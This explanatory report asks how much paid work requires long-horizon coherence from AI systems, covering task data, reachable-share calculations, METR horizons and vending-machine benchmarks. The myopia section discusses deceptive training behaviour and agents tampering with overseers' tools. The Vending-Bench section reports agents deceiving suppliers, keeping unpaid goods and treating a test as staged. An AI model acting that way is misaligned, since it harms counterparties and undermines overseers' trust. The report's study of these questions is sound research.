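# How much economically valuable work requires long-horizon coherence

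## The question and the calculation behind it

Long-horizon coherence is the ability to keep many dependent steps consistent with one goal over a long stretch of work, noticing and repairing errors. An accountant closing a company's books over three weeks needs it, because an entry from the second day has to agree with one from the fifteenth. A clerk answering a customer's question about a refund mostly does not. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems tend to succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, and some safety researchers want to train systems that look only a short way ahead. Either could lead to a short-task system, which people can rely on, or will permit, to do only tasks below some length. How much paid work could such a system do, and how much would still need one agent that stays coherent for days, weeks or months?

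Nearly every published answer is a weighted sum over tasks. The answers differ mainly because researchers use different inputs, so it helps to know where those inputs come from.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

The calculation starts by describing work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took this view, which they called the "machine's-eye" view, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* to explain how computers affect jobs. They asked which tasks a computer could perform and concluded that the computers of the time could perform those that follow explicit rules. Using US data from 1960 to 1998, they found that labour moved out of these routine tasks from the 1970s onwards. Almost half of the estimated effect on demand for college-educated workers came from changes within occupations,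 which a count of jobs gained and lost would have missed.

Autor's (2013) later overview of the field, *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, which a new technology changes task by task. The occupation of airport gate agent, for example, survived, but its tasks changed as machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats, and computers helped agents find alternative flights for travellers.

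### What O\*NET records

For the United States the list of tasks comes from O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. Release 31.0 has 18,838 entries in O\*NET's *Task Statements*, each belonging to exactly one occupation. The ratings attached to them come mostly from surveys, and the survey form is worth a look, because its questions set the limits of what anyone can compute from the answers. The version for nannies in the U.S. Department of Labor's *O\*Net Data Collection, Individuals and Households* (2023) lists 19 tasks, from helping with homework to performing first aid. For each task, respondents say

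- whether it is relevant to the occupation at all;
- how often people in the occupation perform it, on seven steps from "once per year or less" to "hourly or more often";
- how important it is, on five steps from "not important" to "extremely important".

The form has no question about how long a task takes, so O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file, which holds the results for 911 occupations, has scales for importance, relevance and frequency but no field for duration. Frequency is not a reliable substitute, because although a task done every hour can hardly take longer than an hour, a task done once a year might take ten minutes or ten weeks.

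Without task durations, it is hard to sort the economy's work by length. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, report that other public datasets do not supply them either. Researchers therefore have to survey workers, observe them, or get estimates from a language model.

Autor described other weaknesses in O\*NET before language models mattered to the subject. Having one task list per occupation ignores differences between people with the same job title. The list is a snapshot, although tasks move between people and machines all the time. Many of the rating scales are also vague enough to confuse the people filling them in. Autor still found measures built from the database to be useful proxies, but was "only moderately comfortable" with them.

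### Tasks and task instances

A task in O\*NET is a kind of activity, such as "Write fiction or nonfiction prose." Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separate it from a task instance, which is one occurrence of the activity, such as writing the third chapter of a particular novel. Only instances have lengths, and these can vary widely within a task. Preparing a tax return may take an hour for someone with a single salary and weeks for a company with subsidiaries in six countries. When a study gives one number for the length of an O\*NET task, that number is an average or a guess at a typical case, so it doesn't show that some instances take much longer.

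The usual measure of an instance's length is its human completion time, the working time a competent person needs without AI, excluding any waiting. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected 12,078 written instances of 6,648 O\*NET tasks and asked experienced workers how long each would take. Their estimates ranged from less than a minute to over a week. Even this collection has at most two instances of any one task, too few to show how much length varies among instances of the same task.

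Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, keeps its latest measurements on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. There, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people could each take one problem and finish in about an hour.

### Two meanings of "short-horizon"

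The safety case for short horizons is largely about deception. A system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another aim later is giving up reward now for reward later. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this trade with an agent that can press a button, which earns it 1 point in the current training episode but loses it 10 in the next. A "myopic" agent, one that cares only about near-term results, presses the button. Holding back would mean making the same trade as a deceptive system, so a myopic system has less reason to pursue hidden long-run aims. But even a myopic agent may hold back if it is unsure which episode it is in, or if it expects its earlier and later selves to reason as it does. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that long tasks also give an agent more room to tamper with its overseers' tools and lead it into situations that people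 understand less well.

People use "short-horizon" to mean either a limit on the length of tasks a system can complete or a limit on how far into the future its objective extends. A system can have either limit without the other, and *MONA* shows how.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, training favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. Myopic training drops the later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, drop them as well but add a second term to the immediate reward, so that in situation $s$ the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

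$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing what the action leads to, of how much it improves prospects for the rest of the work. Training gives such an agent no incentive to set anything up for later, but the agent may still carry out a long plan because the overseer supplies the foresight. Short-sighted training can produce longer-range coherence even without this help. For example, language models learn by predicting the next fragment of text and still write coherent paragraphs.

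The method mostly gives up strategies that its overseers cannot understand, including some very good ones, rather than task length. This loss can occur on any task with more than one step. But according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a naive version of myopic training might produce agents that cannot plan over the long term at all, which would rule them out for many uses. The experiments in *MONA* do not show which outcome to expect in real work, because those with language models had two steps per episode and the longer sequences took place in a toy grid world.

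An estimate of how much work short-task systems can do bounds the economic value lost to a short-sighted objective only if that objective also shortens the tasks a system can complete. If an agent working for its overseer's approval can complete a month-long project, the estimate is of little use for judging that loss. Conversely, restricting a system to one-hour jobs does not change its objective, and a system with long-run aims could keep them across many such jobs.

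### The reachable share

With a list of tasks, a length for each and a success rate at each length, the calculation is one line:

$$R = \sum_i w_i \, p(t_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

$R$ is the reachable share, the fraction of work a system could do. The weight $w_i$ is task $i$'s share of all work, measured by hours, pay or something else. The length $t_i$ is how long a human takes to complete task $i$, and $p(t_i)$ is the probability that the system succeeds at a task of that length.

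A hypothetical economy has 100 hours of work: 50 in half-hour tasks, 30 in day-long tasks and 20 in month-long tasks. An AI system succeeds at these tasks with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively.

| Length of task | Hours of work | Success rate | Hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| A day | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| A month | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| All | 100 | | 62 |

The reachable share is 62% for a system that may attempt tasks of any length but succeeds less often on longer ones. A strict one-hour cut-off, which counts all work shorter than an hour and none longer, gives 50%. The cut-off suits a system that isn't allowed to take on longer work, although at a realistic success rate of 0.9 even that system reaches only 45%.

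If the success rate had stayed at 0.9 at every task length, $R$ would be 90%. The decline with length therefore lowers $R$ by 28 points, which is the effect of lacking long-horizon coherence in this economy. Of the remaining 62 points, 17 come from tasks that the system fails at least half the time. It gets one month-long project in ten right, and someone has to check the results to identify it.

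Published versions of the sum use different weights and different definitions of success. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully, which it calls "effective AI coverage". It adds up success rates from real conversations, weighting each task by its estimated time and its O\*NET frequency. Data-entry workers rank near the top, although only two of their nine tasks appear in the conversations, because one of those two, reading and entering data from source documents, fills most of their day and Claude does it well. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office software, multiplies the score on each task by the human labour time it requires or by an estimate of its price. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) derives its weights from gross domestic product and counts a task as 1 if the AI's output wins or ties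 and as 0 otherwise. Other studies replace $p$ with an exposure rating, a judgement of whether AI could substantially cut the time a task takes, which is a weaker condition than AI doing the task alone.

### Five assumptions

However good the data, $R$ means what it appears to mean only under five assumptions.

1. Work divides into tasks with definite lengths. Much of it does, but the nannies' form also includes removing hazards and observing children's behaviour for irregularities, duties that last as long as the nanny is in the house. An analyst can record either one as a ten-second glance, repeated all day, or as a single task of eight hours. The value of $p$ changes completely with the choice, and nothing in the data says which is right.

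2. Length stands for the need for coherence. METR gives a good case on each side. Searching ten million words for a few relevant lines takes one person a very long time, but many people could split the job without loss. Debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts, resists splitting. The formula treats the two alike if they take equally long. It also treats a five-minute decision that rests on months of negotiation as a five-minute task.

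3. The weights capture value. The toy economy's 62% comes from counting hours. With an eight-hour day and a 160-hour month, the same 100 hours contain 100 half-hour instances, fewer than four day-long ones and one eighth of a month-long one; counting instances instead of hours gives 88%. Giving the three kinds of task equal weight, as if each were one line in O\*NET, gives 50%. Importance ratings are no safe substitute for hours, since barbers rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, and, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues remark, surely spend far more time cutting hair. Hours, for their part, treat a surgeon's and a porter's as equal.

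4. Success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. A common source for $p$ is METR's time horizon, the human completion time at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The tasks behind it are mostly software work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares them to what a new hire with little background could do, not an experienced employee. On ordinary text-based tasks Mertens and colleagues found success falling much more gently with length. Records of real use have a different bias: people choose which tasks to bring, and if they avoid the ones they expect to fail, Anthropic warns, the success rates come out too high.

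5. The value of tasks done separately adds up. A plain sum lets an hour reached in one task make up for an hour missed in another. Economists who model production from tasks usually assume something stricter. In the version that Autor works with, tasks combine more like factors in a product, and output falls to zero if any slice of them goes undone. In practice people would step in. In the toy economy they would have to do most of the month-long work themselves, and also hand out, check and join the half-hour pieces, and $R$ has no term for that labour.

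## What long-horizon coherence is, and when task length measures it

Human completion time measures how much work a task contains, but coherence concerns how the parts of that work depend on each other. Longer tasks often have more interdependent parts, and only where they do is the reachable share a good guide to how much is lost without coherence.

A step is dependent if getting it right requires knowing how earlier steps turned out. A task requires long-horizon coherence when it has many dependent steps over a long stretch of work, and when an early mistake will spoil the result unless someone notices and fixes it. A rough test is to split the task into pieces and give each to a different competent person, with the original instructions but no information about the other pieces. If the assembled result is about as good as if one person had done the whole task, the task needs no more coherence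 than its most demanding piece.

People who call a task "long" may have any of four quantities in mind:

- working time, which human completion time measures;
- elapsed time, which also includes waiting for a reply, a delivery or a court date;
- the number of dependent steps;
- the amount of earlier context a step draws on, from within the task or from years in the job.

A planning application might take six hours of work spread over five months. Whoever handles it has to resume the work after each wait, but good notes make that easy, so the task needs much less coherence than its five-month duration suggests.

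### Four hard cases

The figures in this table are rough guesses, but they show how far the four quantities can diverge.

| Case | Working time | Elapsed time | Dependent steps | Earlier context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand one-hour maths problems | 1,000 hours | Six months for one person | None between problems | None |
| Debugging a complex system | 8 hours | A day or two | Dozens | Everything tried so far |
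| Teaching a semester course | 150 hours | Four months | Dozens, loosely linked | What this class has understood |
| A quick decision by someone with ten years in the firm | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | One | Ten years |

The maths problems pass the splitting test, which supports METR's decision to count them as a one-hour task. The case is less clear if every answer has to be right. A solver who gets each problem right 99% of the time will solve about 990 of the thousand, but has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of solving them all. Solving them all requires reliability rather than coherence, since no problem depends on another. But on a graph of success against task length, the failures would look much like those of an agent that loses track of what it is doing.

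Debugging fails the splitting test because if eight engineers each got an hour and no notes, the last would repeat what the first had ruled out. With a good log of earlier attempts they would do much better, and so might an AI system that starts afresh every hour. The coherence a task requires of any one worker therefore depends partly on how well people can write down the state of the work.

Teaching a semester course consists mostly of tasks that take an hour or two. Schools regularly have a substitute teach one lesson from someone else's notes, and the class loses little. But thirty substitutes in a row would teach a much worse course, because lessons in the twelfth week should respond to what this class misunderstood in the fifth. A list with separate entries for preparing lectures and marking essays would contain only short tasks and wouldn't show how later lessons depend on earlier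 ones.

The experienced employee's decision is the hardest case, because the task has only one step. Say a sales manager takes five minutes to refuse a customer longer payment terms, remembering that the customer paid late in two earlier downturns. If the late payments are recorded in a file, a system that can only do short tasks could read it and decide equally well. If only the manager remembers them, the system would have to question the manager at length or to have followed the account for years. The decision needs context that usually comes from a long stretch of connected work.

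### Low-context and high-context time

The same gap between insiders and newcomers affects what a "two-hour task" means. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who does the equivalent every day. A two-hour task on its scale is one that would take two hours for a "low-context" worker, such as a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than for a "high-context" worker who already knows the project.

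Suppose a company's payroll software miscalculates overtime. The engineer who wrote it finds the fault in 20 minutes, while a contractor needs two hours, mostly to work out how the software is organised. METR's method would record this as a two-hour task, but the engineer's time sheet would show 20 minutes. The difference matters when researchers combine AI test results with data on how workers spend their time. A task that takes the engineer two hours might take the contractor a week, and an agent with a two-hour horizon on METR's scale would probably fail at it. Applying METR's horizons directly to the hours experienced workers report will therefore tend to overestimate the share of work that agents can do, unless the agents are also given those workers' inside knowledge.

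Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of general capability. Missing context is one plausible reason, but not the only one.

METR tries to keep expertise, which is distinct from context, out of the measurement by timing people who already have the relevant training. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that the aim is to measure something like the number of actions a task requires. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that this treats different kinds of difficulty as the same. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but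 far fewer people know how to do the second. Rein agreed that difficulty for people is worth measuring too, but said it doesn't explain why models that solve olympiad problems still fail at everyday chores.

The separation is imperfect. One of METR's longer tasks is to find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for scrambling data. Rein describes the task as depending more on expertise than on sequences of actions, because the solver has to know which published attacks to adapt.

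### Effective horizon length and t-AGI

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines put AI systems on a scale of time before METR did. It estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system capable of transforming the economy. One input was the "effective horizon length" of the training problem, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. A system's prediction of the next word in a text can be checked immediately, while its decisions in running a company might take months to evaluate. The longer the horizon, the more computation the system needs to learn each lesson. Effective horizon length describes feedback during training, so it does not directly limit the length of the tasks that the finished system can do.

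Richard Ngo's scale, from *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), is closer to METR's. He defines a "t-AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. The time limit applies only to the experts. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in images. A one-hour AGI would do most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions, and a one-month AGI would found startups and supervise large projects. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything, because people can almost always break longer projects into parts that don't require the full picture. One reader objected that learning a profession from scratch takes people longer than a year.

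This is a far more demanding standard than a METR horizon, which requires only a 50% success rate on a particular set of tasks. Ngo bases his case for ordering abilities by time on coherence, which he considers very hard even for humans. He also argues that the longer a language model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data.

Comments under Ngo's post raise some of the best objections to using length at all. One commenter pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could draw on years of built-up intuition to give one-second answers about string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time. The same commenter argued that language models seemed closer to summarising a 10,000-page book than to designing a new type of lidar, a laser-based sensor, even if both tasks took a month, because the designer spends the month building concepts that nobody had before. Ngo replied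 that an expert with a month would also explore a rich set of connected ideas in the book, so AI would produce passable summaries long before it produced better ones than the expert's. He expected AI to become capable of different one-month tasks at different times, but closer together than people would otherwise guess.

Another commenter disagreed with Cotra about training. If a system can learn mostly on short tasks and then needs only a little practice on longer ones, training it for long-horizon ability takes much less compute. The commenter put the difference at something like $10^{29}$ versus $10^{36}$ computing operations, a factor of ten million.

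### A constant chance of failure

Why would an agent that can do a day's work be unable to do two? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a very simple answer. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. Then its probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The same formula describes radioactive decay, with $T_{50}$ as the half-life. At half the horizon the agent succeeds with probability $2^{-1/2}$, or 71%. At double the horizon the figure is 25%, and at ten times the horizon it is $2^{-10}$, about 0.1%. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

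Under this model, the agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. It reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as that horizon, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. With a ten-hour horizon, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks just under nine minutes long.

The formula follows if a task is a sequence of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord takes a good fit as a hint that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. If an agent could notice and fix its errors, it could still finish after failing a subtask, and its success rate would fall more slowly as tasks got longer. The inference is suggestive at best, because the thousand maths problems would produce the same curve if every answer had to be right, even though solving them doesn't require keeping track of earlier work.

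Ord tested the idea on data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon. Judged by eye, the exponential curve fitted roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the exponential curve is right, a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was about a quarter (15 minutes compared with 59). Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that it was roughly a fifth, which is further from the prediction.

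Humans departed from the curve more clearly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them about 6% at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. They may have been better at repairing mistakes. Ord noted that the difference could also come from pooling data on people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early, so the stronger ones account for most of the success on long tasks, and the combined curve flattens even if each person's failure rate is constant.

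In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had changed his mind. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which adds a number $k$ that lets the failure rate change during the task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the original model, and with $k$ below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Putting those values into the formula gives these success rates:

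| Task length | Constant rate ($k = 1$) | AI agents ($k = 0.6$) | Humans ($k = 0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of $T_{50}$ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half of $T_{50}$ | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| $T_{50}$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double $T_{50}$ | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times $T_{50}$ | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks, and worse on short ones. Ord also notes that $k$ has changed little as models have improved. The models' horizons grew because the failure rate dropped throughout the task, but the human and AI curves still differ in shape.

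Differences between tasks could produce a falling failure rate even if agents never repaired their errors. Ord's original paper noted that each task could have its own constant failure rate and the average over all of them would still decline. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours for an agent running GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's standard procedure is six runs per task, and if every run were a coin toss, only about one task in 32 would come out the same way all six times. Much of the apparent chance of failing per minute is therefore a difference between tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, and length accounts for only part of that difference.

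None of these curves is much help at the extremes of reliability. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but according to Ord, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. We can't tell from the data which is right, and a lot of useful work needs 99% reliability or more.

### Running a vending machine for a year

A more direct way to test coherence is to use a very long sequence of easy steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) does this with a simulated vending machine. The AI agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 for the site. It finds wholesalers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and tells a helper agent when to refill the machine. The simulation generates the suppliers' replies and the customers' purchases, and the purchases vary with price, weather and day of the week. The agent sees only the latest 30,000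 tokens (fragments of text) of its history, but it can write notes and search them. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the models of early 2025, with an average final net worth of $2,218 across five runs. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, the agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock, concluded that the business had collapsed and declared it closed. It then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept leaving its account.

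Other models drifted instead. Agents used their tools less as the simulation went on, with a marked drop after about 120 days, and o3-mini went through stretches of only waiting for the next day. Failures had no clear connection to when the agent's history outgrew its 30,000-token limit, so Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits do not explain the breakdowns.

One person also played for five hours and finished with $844, though a single player is a weak baseline. The session covered 67 simulated days, so a full year at the same pace would take about 27 hours. By human completion time, running this business for a year is a task of three or four working days.

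*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, simulates a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The benchmark remains unusually long for an AI test: a company slide reproduced in AI Engineer (2026) lists it at 2,000 turns and the other tests at 175 or fewer.

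GPT-6 Astra now leads with an average balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). According to Andon Labs, the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In this simulation, at least, the best models no longer lose focus the way their predecessors did.

They still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. But a low balance is no longer good evidence of incoherence. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only twelfth. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.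 It also recognised the test and assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was staged. Ruthlessness affects the balance too. All three models in the September test deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

In *MerchantBench*, a similar simulation that includes a human comparison, agents run an online store for 365 days with 26 tools and data on nearly 100,000 real products. Over 48 runs with eight models, the best configuration ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. As with the vending machine, final assets depend on both coherence and commercial judgement, so the gap is an upper limit on how much incoherence could have reduced the agents' assets.

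Outside simulations, the record is short and the results so far are poor. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with real businesses and run them. One business, which sells same-day funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. Another had made four sales and lost $177. Many human founders also start with few sales and a loss, so without a human comparison it's hard to say how much of the loss comes from the AI.

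### When length is a fair proxy

Length works best as a proxy for coherence on tasks like those METR selects, which are self-contained, include their context in the instructions and are hard to split up. Longer tasks of this kind usually have more steps that depend on one another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also checks whether length predicts failure, which it must for a time horizon to be meaningful. The paper drops a set of tasks from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The average factor on METR's original tasks is about 1.8. Even when a set passes this check, models could be failing the longer tasks because they are more difficult or require expertise the models lack.

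Task length overstates the need for coherence when the work is a large batch of separate items, or when people are slowed by something that doesn't slow a computer, such as reading speed. Entering a thousand-hour batch of one-hour items into the reachable-share sum as a single task gives it a success rate near zero, when it should get the rate for a one-hour task. Measuring length in calendar time makes the error worse because it includes time spent waiting.

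Task length understates the need for long-horizon coherence when a short task depends on a long history, as the sales manager's five-minute task does, or when a task list splits up a connected responsibility such as teaching a course. These tasks therefore get success rates that are too high. Less structured work may too, since Kwa and colleagues found much lower performance on it, although unclear goals may explain that result as much as loss of coherence does. Understating and overstating the need push the estimate of the reachable share in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on how many of the economy's hours go to batches and how many go to work that only an insider can do quickly.

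## How long the tasks in the economy are

O\*NET does not record how long tasks take. The American Time Use Survey has tracked how Americans spend their days for over two decades, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that its categories are too coarse to separate one work task from another.

The available figures for task length come from language models, workers and timed attempts. The typical task takes between 25 minutes and four hours, depending on the collection of tasks. The long end of the distribution is much less certain, and it matters more here because it determines how much work a system limited to short tasks would miss.

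### Asking a language model

A team at a 2025 hackathon run with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how much coherence the economy's work requires. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, estimate how long a person would take to do each O\*NET task that can be done remotely, excluding waiting time. To calibrate the estimates, they estimated about a hundred tasks by hand, using data where they could find any, and adjusted the prompt and the choice of model until the model's answers were close enough to theirs.

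In the resulting distribution, about 80% of tasks need eight hours of work or less. Few need more than a week, and only a handful need more than six months. The share was also about 80% in four of the five occupation groups with the most remote work, the exception being architecture and engineering. The team concluded that coherence mattered less than they had expected.

The model gave a lower and an upper bound for each task, and these are often far apart. Three quarters of the lower bounds were a day or less, while the same share of the upper bounds were six days or less. The headline figure of 80% within eight hours therefore fits the lower bounds much better. For nine tasks in ten, the upper bound was at most ten times the lower one, which still allows a range such as two to twenty hours.

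Vaguely described tasks have the widest ranges. The range for "Conduct research in a particular field of knowledge and publish findings" is 40 hours to one year. The team gives the ratio as 216, which is correct only if a year means 360 days of 24 hours. With a working year of about 2,000 hours, the ratio is 50. Some of the longest durations may therefore be calendar time, although the question was about working time.

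The team calibrated the model by tuning it to agree with their own guesses, so that agreement is no evidence that the guesses were right. They acknowledge that people find durations hard to estimate, and they hoped to replace the figures with experimental data.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a different problem when they asked a language model for durations directly. Multiplied by O\*NET's frequencies, the answers added up to more hours than people work in a week. The durations may have been too long, but the excess could also come from frequencies that are too high or tasks that people do at the same time. They then used the model only to judge which of two tasks takes longer, and calculated durations from those rankings and the length of the working day. In five occupations, the resulting order agreed with one from 10 or 11 workers about as well as a typical worker agreed with the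 group. Language models thus seem better at ranking tasks by length than at estimating how long they take, but we can't tell from a ranking how many tasks take longer than a day.

### Estimates from real conversations

Chat transcripts show actual task instances. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations from the Claude.ai app and estimate how many hours a competent professional would have needed to do the work without AI. They told Claude to assume that the professional had the necessary skills, tools and "all relevant context and background information". The estimates are therefore for high-context workers, whereas METR times people who are new to the task.

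The average was 1.4 hours. Management tasks averaged 2.0 hours, legal tasks 1.8 and education tasks 1.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 hours for food preparation, maintenance and transport. Because Claude sometimes gave extreme estimates, such as years for a programming task, Anthropic took the median estimate for each O\*NET task and then averaged the medians, weighting each by the task's number of conversations.

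Tamkin and McCrory checked Claude's time estimates in two ways. First, they ran different wordings of the prompt on 1,800 conversations, and the answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that Claude's estimates are consistent, but they could still be wrong. The second check was more informative. It used 1,000 software jobs from open-source projects, for which developers had recorded both a forecast and the actual time spent. Claude saw only the title and description of each job.

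| Estimates compared with actual times | Rank correlation | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own forecasts | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic calls Claude's estimates only slightly worse than the developers', which is fair for ranking jobs by length. But on a logarithmic scale, which measures how many times longer one job is than another, the developers' forecasts account for about 45% of the variation and Claude's for about 21%. Claude also overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones. If it does the same with conversations, its average may be roughly right while its count of very long tasks is too low. Tamkin and McCrory could compare Claude's estimates with recorded times only in software.

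Even perfect estimates would describe only the work people bring to a chatbot. People choose tasks they expect Claude to help with, and they may bring one section of a report that takes three weeks to write. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that a single conversation can span several O\*NET tasks. The 1.4 hours is therefore the typical size of a request to Claude in 2025, and it should change as the product does, even if the economy's work stays the same.

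A later estimate shows how much the method matters. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same prompt on a million conversations from November 2025 and found an average of 3.1 hours, more than twice as long. People may have started bringing larger tasks, but the report also averaged over conversations instead of medians, which gives very long estimates more weight. The average was 1.7 hours for requests that businesses sent through Anthropic's API, where the researchers could see only single requests with their replies and could not link those from the same project.

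### Asking workers

Workers know things about their jobs that task descriptions leave out. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, people with at least six months in an occupation estimated how long its tasks take. By their estimates, the median task instance takes 2.75 hours, and one in ten takes more than 25 hours.

The respondents estimated times for written scenarios rather than for tasks they remembered from their own last week. GPT-5 wrote each scenario in about 150 words and had to include everything needed to do the task. This rules out work that depends on a shared drive full of files or on weeks of exchanges with a client. Some scenarios also reveal how long the task takes. For example, one that a worker put at 30 minutes describes a 30-minute video call. Nearly all respondents estimated the time after reading five finished AI answers, which may have influenced how much work they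 thought the task involved. The researchers removed implausible times, which was sensible but could also have excluded a few tasks that really are very long.

People underestimate how much of their time long jobs will take, even for work they are about to do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses data from a trial in which experienced open-source developers forecast how long 246 jobs on their own projects would take. Their median forecast of 1.5 hours was close to the actual median of 1.2, but they expected jobs of more than four hours to take up 9% of their time, and such jobs took up 32%. The trial's design explains part of this gap. Developers were supposed to pick jobs they expected to finish within two hours, so a job could run over its forecast by much more than it could come in under it.

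### Timing people

Timing people as they work avoids the need to estimate how long a task takes, but someone has to set up the task and pay people to do it. At METR's rate of $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, one attempt at a month-long task of 160 hours would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, and the person might fail. The longest of the 96 tasks in METR's collection that Tadepalli counts as properly timed took 18.5 hours.

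METR's procedure also tends to make tasks look shorter. It counts only successful attempts, so if the slower half of the participants give up, the recorded length comes from the faster half. Participants also earn a bonus for beating everyone else's time. METR regards the results as closer to a lower bound. Using newcomers makes tasks look longer, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

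A larger limitation is that METR's staff chose the tasks to test AI systems over a wide range of lengths. The collection can show how long a given task takes, but it can't be used to estimate the mix of short and long tasks in the economy.

### Why the figures differ

| Collection | Where the lengths come from | Typical length | Long end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote O\*NET tasks (Apart study) | Language model | Mostly under 8 hours | About 20% over 8 hours |
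| Claude.ai conversations (Anthropic) | Language model | Average 1.4 hours | Not given |
| Claude.ai conversations (Appel and colleagues) | Language model | Average 3.1 hours | Not given |
| Written O\*NET scenarios (Mertens and colleagues) | Workers' estimates | Median 2.75 hours | 10% over 25 hours |
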